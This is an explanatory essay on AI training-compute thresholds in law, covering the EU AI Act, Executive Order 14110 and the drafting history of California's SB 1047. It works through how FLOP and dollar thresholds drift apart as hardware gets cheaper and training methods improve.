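# How fast dollar-cost and FLOP thresholds for AI training go out of date

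## Training thresholds and the two units they are written in

A training threshold is a legal line that determines which artificial intelligence models a law covers, based on the resources used to train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a fixed value and gives closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Under American banking law, for example, banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heavier supervision. Legislators have mostly written AI thresholds in one of two units. A FLOP threshold, or FLOP line, applies to the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, and a dollar threshold, or dollar line, applies to the cost of that computing.

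Two FLOP thresholds have mattered most. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 51*).

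### Why the line comes before the test

Regulators want some duties to apply before training ends, so they cannot rely only on testing finished models and regulating the dangerous ones. For example, a developer required to protect its model from theft needs the protection in place during training. User counts would come even later than test results, after the model is released.

Developers know the size of a training run in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a leading run requires tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, which companies do not commit without a careful plan. The EU relies on this advance knowledge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute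 Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that developers would typically be sure of this one to three weeks before the main run begins.

The size of a training run is also fairly easy to measure and hard to fake. Heim and Koessler contrast it with a benchmark score, which a developer might deliberately lower to escape regulation without making the model less capable. Cutting the number of operations does produce a weaker model, at least as long as the design and training method stay the same. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Because larger runs cost more, a suitably high threshold leaves out startups and university laboratories without a special exemption.

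Thresholds based on training size make sense only if size is related to what a model can do. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as training grows. More computing lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors (for a language model, errors in predicting the next piece of text). Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower loss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The argument therefore depends on three correlations, between computing and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Heim and Koessler grant that each is imperfect and that training size is therefore "only a very crude proxy for risk".

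Critics think training compute is too crude a measure. A 2024 paper by Hooker questioned its link with risk and warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler wrote partly in response, but some of the evidence since then favours the critics. Erben and colleagues report that capability now depends less closely on the main training run, because developers also get large gains from further training afterwards, from data generated by other models, and from extra computing each time the finished model answers a question. They also find that training compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single task, which makes it less suitable for a law concerned with one skill, such as hacking.

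Despite these objections, a training threshold can still serve as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a proper examination. Heim and Koessler defend it only in that role, and Bommasani and colleagues would accept it in roughly that role and no other. A filter can be useful even if it makes a fair number of mistakes, but it is much less useful if those mistakes grow in the same direction every year, as they are likely to when a statute fixes the number.

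### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows fractions. A run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it performs. This total is easy to confuse with a speed, since chip makers advertise operations per second. Nvidia's A100 chip, an example Heim and Koessler use, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s running for a year. A real run would need more chips, because language-model training usually achieves only 20% to 60% of a chip's top speed, according to Erben and colleagues.

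Anyone who knows the design of a model can estimate the total without looking at the machines. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model learns from text that its developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For large models of the standard type, the rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

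The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, works through a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

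Parameters times tokens would have to come to about 130 times as much before this model reached the EU line, and about 1,300 times as much before it reached 10^26. For comparison, Erben and colleagues put a model with 405 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European line and under the American one. (Some newer designs use only part of the model for each token. For those, only the active parameters go into the formula.)

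The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s. At half the chips' top speed of about 300 trillion operations a second, the total is roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size matters only for models very close to a threshold.

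Deciding which operations to include is harder than counting them. The AI Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, includes the main run (pre-training), the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning, which is later training that adapts the model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. Later training can now add much more, which weakens that reason. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for later training in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

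The Commission's guidelines also exclude the computing used for failed experiments and for training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour a smaller one learns to copy, a technique known as distillation. A small model can therefore gain abilities that its own FLOP count does not reflect. Two models with the same official total can differ a good deal in what they can do, even if they were trained at the same time.

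### From operations to dollars, and from operations to capability

To get from a FLOP line to a dollar line takes one more number. Price-performance, or p, is the number of training operations that one dollar buys. It rises when new chips do more work for their price and when rents for existing chips fall. It also rises when developers switch to less precise arithmetic, since halving the precision typically doubles the speed of the same chip, and the Commission's guidelines count a rough operation the same as a precise one. Cost follows by division:

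training cost = training operations ÷ p

In 2024 a dollar bought very roughly 10^18 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. Careful estimates were close to that figure and differed mostly because of what they included. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated $104 million after adding 50% for bugs and failed work. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million, pricing only the final run and assuming a low rent for the chips.

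California's legislators wrote a $100 million threshold into SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. In a 2024 note on the bill, the law firm Foley said that this figure and the executive order's 10^26 operations "currently represent a similar threshold", but it expected $100 million to buy more computing over time.

Both units measure what goes into a model, but the same input can produce a more capable model as developers find better designs, training methods and data. Algorithmic progress, or a, is the factor by which these improvements have cut the operations needed to reach a given capability since a chosen start date. If a capability took 10^26 operations at the start date and later takes a quarter of that, a has risen from 1 to 4. The pace is highly uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates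 ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year.

Effective compute puts models from different years on one scale by combining the two quantities:

effective compute = training operations × a

If a is 4, a run of 10^26 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26, meaning it produces a model that would have taken four times as many operations to train with the starting year's methods. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure. A statute needs a quantity that a company can calculate and a regulator can check, so the laws above set their thresholds in raw operations, although their drafters cared about capability.

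The number of operations a dollar buys and what developers can achieve with each operation both change over time. Suppose a legislature sets one threshold at 10^26 FLOP and another at $100 million in a year when the two coincide, and the number of operations per dollar then doubles. A run that reaches the FLOP threshold now costs $50 million, while a developer can perform 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching the dollar threshold. A $70 million run therefore crosses the FLOP threshold but not the dollar threshold. Better methods also let developers achieve more with the same number of operations, so models just under either threshold become more capable.

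Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the law's purpose and choose a measure that fits it. A legislature worried about dangerous capabilities needs a threshold that tracks capability closely. One that wants to spare small developers needs to consider how much it costs to reach the threshold, and one that wants to monitor the leading developers needs a threshold that rises with their largest training runs. In 2024, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million picked out nearly the same models, so a legislature hardly had to choose between them. Once the two units drift apart, it has to work out which one still covers the models the law was meant to cover.

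## The $100 million line in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have required developers of "covered models" to protect those models from theft, keep the ability to shut them down, and follow a written plan for preventing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

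Almost all of this applied only to developers of a "covered model," so much of the argument over the bill was about how to define that term. The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The amendments replaced the definition's test of size or capability with a test of size and cost.

### From a capability test to a price

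The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined covered models without reference to cost. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmark tests. Another clause covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The bill counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the number format.

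Because the words "in 2024" were misplaced, the bill, read literally, covered a training run of 10^26 operations in 2024 but not one of the same size in 2025, unless the later model qualified through its benchmark scores. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for an April hearing, that the words had been left in by mistake during an earlier redraft and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

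The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, brought back the year in a more useful place. It covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the year. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The year now set the standard of comparison, so a later model expected to meet that standard would be covered however few operations its training took.

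In the terms of the previous section, the April text set a line in effective compute. If a is algorithmic progress since 2024, the number of operations that brought a model under the law was roughly:

operations at the line ≈ 10^26 ÷ a

If a had reached 4, the line would have fallen to 2.5 × 10^25 operations. It would then have covered a developer who trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of perhaps $30 million at 2024 prices, even though no legislator or official had changed a number.

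This clause was weak because nobody could look up its standard of comparison. In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the training compute of the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. A developer would therefore have had to estimate how well a model ten times larger than any then known would have scored, and predict, before training, whether its own model would do as well. Scaling laws make such estimates possible, but two honest developers could easily have reached different answers.

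The April text also exempted harmless models through a "limited duty exemption". To claim it, a developer had to certify that its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than some model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would have no greater general capability. As methods improved, the capability clause would have covered cheaper and cheaper models, and the exemption would have exempted those well behind the dangerous ones. But developers had to judge a model before it existed, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

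By then the capability clause had gone too. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics had worried the clause would eventually catch smaller models. They were right, because a threshold based on capability must cover smaller and cheaper models as methods improve. That helps a legislature concerned with dangerous capabilities, but it is a serious drawback if the legislature has promised to leave small companies alone.

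Wiener chose to keep the promise. At a public meeting reported in Transformer's *Wiener*, he announced that a model would be covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. The 5 June amendment made this change.

| Version (2024) | Operations | Capability | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | More than 10^26 "in 2024" | Or similar benchmark performance | None |
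| Amended, 16 April | More than 10^26 | Or performance equal to a 2024 model of that size | None |
| Amended, 5 June | More than 10^26 | None | And more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation |
| Enrolled, 3 September | More than 10^26, open to revision from 2027 | None | And more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation |

### What the dollar figure was for

The $100 million figure predates the June amendment. *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump from the day after the bill's introduction, mentioned that a system of 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million to train. The figure only described what the operations threshold meant in practice until the amendment made it a legal condition.

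The reason, Wiener told the meeting, was that "We're not looking to cover startups" or people making smaller models. Ari Kagan, whose organisation Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill, said it was aimed at a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The bill's opening findings also called for startups and academic researchers to have access to AI innovation and computing. A dollar figure suits this purpose because founders and professors know whether they have $100 million to spend on computing, but few could say offhand how many operations they will use.

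In mid-2024, the $100 million threshold exempted almost no developers that the 10^26-operation threshold didn't already exempt. It would help small developers later, as cheaper computing let more of them afford runs of 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. Responding to what it called misconceptions about the bill, the Assembly committee stressed that only the legislature could change the dollar figure.

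The change from "or" to "and" dismayed some supporters of the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the "Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further", he wrote. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. From then on, the dollar figure would decide which models the law covered, and the strongest uncovered model would improve as computing got cheaper and methods got better.

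Mowshowitz did not think this ruined the bill. He argued that the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run, so the law would still cover the most capable models, and that others would already have trained bigger models than anyone's $100 million model in 2026. His defence holds if the danger comes from whichever model is the most advanced at the time. It is weaker if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, because a developer behind the leaders will eventually reach that level for less than $100 million. The June text would have exempted that developer, which the April text would have covered.

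### Fine-tuning and the power to update

A law on large training runs must also settle who is responsible when one company modifies a model that another trained. The June amendment made the second company responsible if it fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original training compute. Later that month, the Assembly committee proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute would create a new covered model and become its developer. Below that threshold, the original developer would remain responsible.

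This threshold had no dollar condition at first. On 2 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in many AI companies, complained in a letter to Wiener that the bill therefore applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The complaint was fair, and Wiener's amendments two weeks later addressed it. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they added a permanent minimum of $10 million, so anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer.

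At 2024 prices the $10 million minimum made little difference. If a dollar bought about 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so anyone who reached the operations threshold had already spent more than $10 million. The minimum would have begun to matter only when computing was three times cheaper.

The Assembly committee had a deeper doubt about the fine-tuning threshold. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore alter a model considerably while staying far below any threshold the legislature was considering, and the original developer would be responsible for a great deal of possible tampering.

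The final wording also left a gap. In the version sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy, as a "derivative", if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $5 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of this kind. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz sensibly read the bill as making the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tuning by others.

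The enrolled bill had separate rules for updating its dollar and operations figures. From January 2026, the dollar amount would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. That index tracks the prices of ordinary goods, which are a poor guide to the price of computing.

The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The new figures had to reflect technological developments and scientific literature, and the agency had to set them to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. It also had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, along with any similar federal thresholds. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the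 result. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures stayed in force.

The Assembly committee had asked for this power because it thought 10^26 could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, and then it would make no sense to test them all rigorously five years later, when far larger ones existed.

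The agency, however, "cannot change the monetary thresholds", according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of August 2024. The committee recognized that the legislature might have to pass a new law if a run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved capable of critical harm. It treated this as a future possibility, although some estimates already put the cost of such a run at about $70 million.

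The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, later wrote that the final bill contained no provision for updating its threshold except for inflation. The enrolled text shows that this is right about the $100 million but wrong about the 10^26 operations, which the agency had to update. In practice, though, the institute was nearly right. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, lowering the operations figure would bring in no new models, since a model had to pass both tests. As Mowshowitz noticed, the agency could then have changed the law's coverage only by raising the figure, which would have exempted some models.

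### Which costs count

The enrolled bill did not ask what a developer had actually paid. It took the quantity of computing power used to train the model and valued it at what cloud companies charged on average when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that price. In other words:

cost under the bill = computing used for training × average cloud price when training starts

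Using prices at the start of training was an improvement on the 5 June wording, which left the developer to assess prices "at the time of training". That phrase is ambiguous for a run that lasts months while prices fall. With the price fixed at the start, a developer could work out in advance whether the law would apply. It needed to know this because several of the duties began before training did.

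Because SB 1047 valued computing at market prices, a company that owned its data centre had to count the computing as if it had rented it from a cloud company. The figure did not depend on what a company had paid for chips, buildings and electricity, or on any private discount from a cloud supplier. Two companies that did the same training on the same date should therefore have arrived at about the same figure, even if one had spent much less.

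The threshold counted only the cost of computing power, so it excluded salaries and the price of buying or licensing data. Changes to the bill's penalties support this reading. Earlier versions set the maximum fine as a share of the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor". The enrolled version set it at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, again at average cloud prices. The narrow definition of cost therefore limited both the fines and the number of models covered. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million.

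Other costs were harder to place:

- **Failed runs and experiments.** The bill referred to the computing "used" to train a model, and did not specify whether this included abandoned attempts. Without the 50% that Clark added for bugs and failed work, his estimate for 10^26 operations falls from $104 million to about $69 million, well below the line.
- **The developer's own later training.** The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a model that was already covered. It gave no rule for adding a developer's later training to the main run when neither reached the threshold alone. Mowshowitz assumed in his guide that the $100 million included it.
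- **Artificial training data.** Generating data with another model takes computing, but the bill did not specify whether that computing went into the total.
- **The choice of price.** Cloud companies charge different prices for different chips and contracts, and the bill did not indicate which to average. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Clark of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on rented A100 chips, an older model.

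In 2024 each of these choices could have decided whether a run of 10^26 operations was covered. The European Commission has since answered similar questions about the EU's threshold in its guidelines. SB 1047 instead relied on the developer's reasonable assessment, and a developer who concluded that its model fell below the line had no duty to report the calculation.

The bill provided a partial outside check by requiring cloud companies to assess whether a customer using enough computing to train a covered model intended to do so. But a developer training on its own chips has no supplier watching the total, and the largest developers are the most likely to own their chips. The details would not have mattered for a run costing several times $100 million, but they would have mattered a good deal for a developer with a budget close to the line and a reason to stay under it.

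### The objections and the veto

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" as protection for startups, arguing that even young AI companies routinely had training costs above it. Its evidence was that several had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for one model, while a company might spread the money it raised over several models and would spend some of it on staff and data. The fundraising therefore shows that some startups could afford to cross the line, not that they routinely did.

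The firm also argued that the thresholds would soon catch many more companies. It pointed out that training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and that at least three models had already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But the firm misapplied that figure, which was the fine-tuning threshold and counted only the computing used to modify a model that was already covered. A new model had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered.

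Its better argument was that the limits the United States put on exports of "supercomputers" in the 1990s, which were defined in operations per second, would apply to today's smartphones. This is a good example of how a threshold set in operations can go out of date. The $100 million condition, however, was meant to prevent this. Cheaper computing alone could never push a small training run over that amount, so a startup would be covered only if it spent as much as a large company.

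Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he asked whether a threshold should be based on "the cost and number of computations" or whether the state should instead assess a system's actual risks. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models, he wrote, might prove just as dangerous or more so.

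Newsom also thought the bill covered too much. In passages quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He objected that a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.

These objections apply whether the threshold is set in operations or dollars. Training size can still serve as a first filter, and SB 1047 did require developers of covered models to assess the actual risk of critical harm. But Newsom was right that the bill would not have required anyone to examine a dangerous model below the threshold. The April draft partly addressed this problem with a capability clause, which would have covered smaller models as they matched the large models of 2024. The clause relied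 on general benchmarks, so it might still have missed a narrow model built for biology, for example. The legislature removed it to reassure small developers, which left the bill more open to Newsom's objection about small models.

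## Three ways a fixed threshold can lose its meaning

People on every side of the SB 1047 debate expected its thresholds to go out of date, but they had different failures in mind. Newsom worried about small but dangerous models. Andreessen Horowitz worried about startups, while Mowshowitz counted on the largest developers to stay far above the thresholds.

Three quantities can change while the number in the statute stays the same. Capability at the line is the effective compute of the strongest model a developer can train without crossing the threshold. Entry cost is what a developer must spend on training to reach the threshold. Distance from the frontier is the ratio of the largest training run at the time to the threshold. A threshold can hold steady by one of these measures and go out of date quickly by another, depending on whether it is set in dollars or FLOP.

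### Deriving the rates

F is the FLOP threshold and D is the dollar threshold. As before, p is the number of operations a dollar buys, and a is algorithmic progress since the start date. Frontier spending, s, is the computing cost of the most expensive training run at the time.

A developer who stays under a FLOP threshold can use at most F operations. Better methods make each operation worth a operations of the starting year, so:

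capability at a FLOP line = F × a

A developer who stays under a dollar threshold can spend at most D dollars. The money buys D × p operations, and better methods again multiply their worth by a:

capability at a dollar line = D × p × a

Better training methods raise the capability of models that fall below a fixed threshold in FLOP or dollars. Cheaper computing raises it further only under a dollar threshold, because the same budget buys more compute. Models below a dollar threshold can therefore improve faster than those below a FLOP threshold.

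By contrast, the entry cost of a FLOP threshold falls as computing gets cheaper, because F operations cost F ÷ p dollars at p operations per dollar. The entry cost of a dollar threshold stays at D dollars, leaving aside inflation.

entry cost of a FLOP line = F ÷ p

entry cost of a dollar line = D

For the distance from the frontier, note that a run costing s dollars uses s × p operations. Dividing by the threshold in its own unit gives:

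distance of a FLOP line from the frontier = s × p ÷ F

distance of a dollar line from the frontier = s ÷ D

As training budgets grow, frontier runs exceed both the dollar-cost and FLOP thresholds by a wider margin. Cheaper computing widens the margin only for the FLOP threshold, because the same budget then buys more operations. Even if the leading developers stopped raising their budgets, their runs would keep using more operations.

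The earlier example of two equivalent thresholds can show how large these effects are. Suppose the largest training run of the day is exactly at both thresholds when the legislature sets them. Some years later, a dollar again buys twice as many operations, methods are four times as efficient, and the leading developer spends $600 million on a run.

| | FLOP line of 10^26 | Dollar line of $100 million |
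|---|---|---|
| Capability at the line | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Entry cost | $50 million | $100 million |
| Distance from the frontier | 12 times | 6 times |

The dollar threshold does worse on capability and better on the other two measures. In every row, the two thresholds differ by a factor of two, the same factor by which the price of computing has fallen. Algorithmic progress doesn't affect this gap, because it raises capability equally at both thresholds and does not enter the other formulas. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the two thresholds would stay equivalent however fast methods improved.

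Algorithmic progress still matters. It accounts for the entire fourfold rise in capability at the FLOP threshold, and a legislature cannot avoid its effect by setting the threshold in a different unit.

The gap matters most for a capability that lies between the two thresholds. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 5 × 10^26. With the later year's methods, a developer needs 1.25 × 10^26 operations to train it, which costs $62.5 million. The FLOP threshold covers this developer, but the dollar threshold does not. Once methods are more than five times as efficient as in the starting year, the FLOP threshold will no longer cover the model either.

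### Why cheaper chips do not make a FLOP line riskier

Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper hardware doesn't change how many operations a given capability takes, so it doesn't affect the risk from a model at a given FLOP threshold. But they note that it lets more developers afford to cross the threshold. Those developers then have to comply with the law, and the regulator has to supervise them.

A regulator might respond by raising the FLOP threshold to exempt the newcomers. Heim and Koessler consider this a legitimate choice but point out that it means accepting more risk. If the regulator raises F in proportion to p, the entry cost stays constant and the FLOP threshold becomes a dollar threshold, so capability at the threshold grows at the faster rate.

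A threshold that tracks capability, like the one in SB 1047's April draft, has an entry cost of F ÷ (p × a), which falls much faster than F ÷ p as methods improve. In the example above, it would be only $12.5 million. Heim and Koessler therefore think algorithmic progress can be a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. The reason to raise it applies mainly after a regulator has begun lowering it, because better methods alone do not make 10^26 operations cheaper.

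They add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because risk depends on more than capability. If AI helps network defenders more than attackers, or if society gets better at coping with misuse, a model of a given capability becomes less dangerous. The regulator could then lower the threshold more slowly, leave it alone or even raise it.

The EU's AI Act groups hardware with methods when it tells the Commission to amend its thresholds in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding, because more efficient hardware doesn't change the risk from a model trained with 10^25 operations. More efficient hardware might still justify a change if the aim is to limit the number of developers under supervision. The wording would make sense for a dollar threshold,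 because cheaper hardware raises the capability of the models that fall below the threshold.

### Wider access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) looks at the same changes from the developers' side. It models training as two conversions, from dollars to operations and from operations to performance. Progress in either conversion lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and lets a given budget produce a better model (the performance effect).

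In the notation used above, a capability that takes K operations with the starting year's methods costs K ÷ (p × a) to reproduce, and a budget of i dollars buys i × p × a of effective compute. The change in capability at a dollar line is therefore the performance effect for a developer who spends D. The access effect is larger than the fall in the cost of reaching a FLOP line, because it includes better methods as well as cheaper computing. In the example, reaching 10^26 operations still costs $50 million, but reproducing the capability that 10^26 operations once bought costs $12.5 million.

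Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company can train one first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then the large company's models are far better, so it can keep discovering new capabilities before anyone else.

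Their example shows why a law might target the frontier and why covering only the frontier isn't enough. If the large company is the first to meet each new danger, supervising it gives society an early warning. But the danger later spreads to developers who spend too little to cross a dollar threshold, and eventually to some who use too few operations to cross a FLOP threshold. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and they want governments to use the delay to prepare defences. They think that in some fields, such as biology, a better model may not be able to undo harm done by a weaker one.

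The example so far assumes constant budgets, but the leading developers have raised theirs. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Because of higher spending alone, a dollar threshold set at the frontier in 2020 would have been up to about 22 times too low to mark the frontier three years later.

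However, the size of the leaders' training runs does not always measure their advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending could add almost nothing. When leaders approach a ceiling, smaller developers catch up in capability even as the largest run moves further above the threshold. The gap between the largest run and the threshold then exaggerates how much more dangerous the leading model is than a model at the threshold.

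### A test case from image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) give a case in which the cost in dollars fell much further than the number of operations. They found that EfficientNet, a newer design, could match the accuracy of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 with a tenth of the operations. They also reported that the cost of training to about that accuracy had fallen 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

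The tenfold saving in operations took four years and the 184-fold fall in price took 11 months, so we can't divide 184 by 10 and credit the remaining factor of 18 to cheaper computing. The prices come from Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a public contest that recorded the cloud cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 result to September 2017, which must be a mistake, because Stanford DAWN's results table lists the $2,323 entry in October 2017 and the $12.60 entry in September 2018.

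EfficientNet cannot have contributed to that fall at all, since its designers published it in 2019. The $12.60 entry used ResNet-50 itself.

The starting price was also high. It came from a larger network, ResNet-152, and another entry from the same month reached the target for $1,113, which would make the fall 88-fold. By March 2020, when the contest closed, the lowest price was $7.43, only 1.7 times lower than 18 months earlier. The 184-fold fall is therefore not a reliable guide to how much prices fall each year.

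Google's entries show more clearly why the cost fell. In March 2018, Google trained ResNet-50 on one of its Cloud TPU machines for $82.07. In September, the same training cost $12.60 on what the table lists as the same setup, with newer software. Training time fell from about 12 hours 27 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, a factor of 4.5. The hourly price, calculated by dividing cost by time, fell from about $6.60 to $4.60, a factor of 1.4. Together, these reductions cut the cost by a factor of 6.5.

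The lower hourly price clearly belongs in p. The shorter training time is ambiguous because the software might have used the chips better or reached the target in fewer operations, and the table does not record operations. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* credits some of the contest's early gains to simple software updates and others to new designs and ways of processing data. Hernandez and Brown list better chips, better algorithms, better use of the hardware and cheaper cloud services among the causes of the fall.

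A fairer comparison uses periods of equal length. Pilz and colleagues cite a fall in the cost of 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or roughly 200-fold in four years. Dividing this by the tenfold reduction in operations between 2015 and 2019 leaves a factor of about 20 for cheaper and better-used computing. The estimate is crude because the periods overlap by only two years, but like the formulas, it implies that a budget fixed in dollars became generous for this task much faster than one fixed in operations.

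The gap is probably not the same size for the largest language models. Their developers already achieve 20% to 60% of their chips' top speed, so using the hardware better could give at most a one-time fivefold increase in p. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that price-performance improves by a factor of only about 1.3 per year.

### Are hardware and methods really separate?

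The formulas treat p and a as numbers that can be multiplied together. Hernandez and Brown did the same when they combined 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs with a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and estimated that effective compute had grown by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. Multiplying the two numbers is a sound way to account for past growth, but it is less reliable as a forecast because a change in one can cause a change in the other.

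Researchers design methods for particular machines. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. A method that looks efficient today might have looked useless on chips from ten years ago.

DeepSeek, for example, fitted the design of its V3 model to the 2,048 Nvidia chips it trained on, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This saving counts as algorithmic progress, but it depends on hardware that can move data quickly between chips. DeepSeek also raised p by doing much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which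 works only if the chip supports them and the training method tolerates the lower precision.

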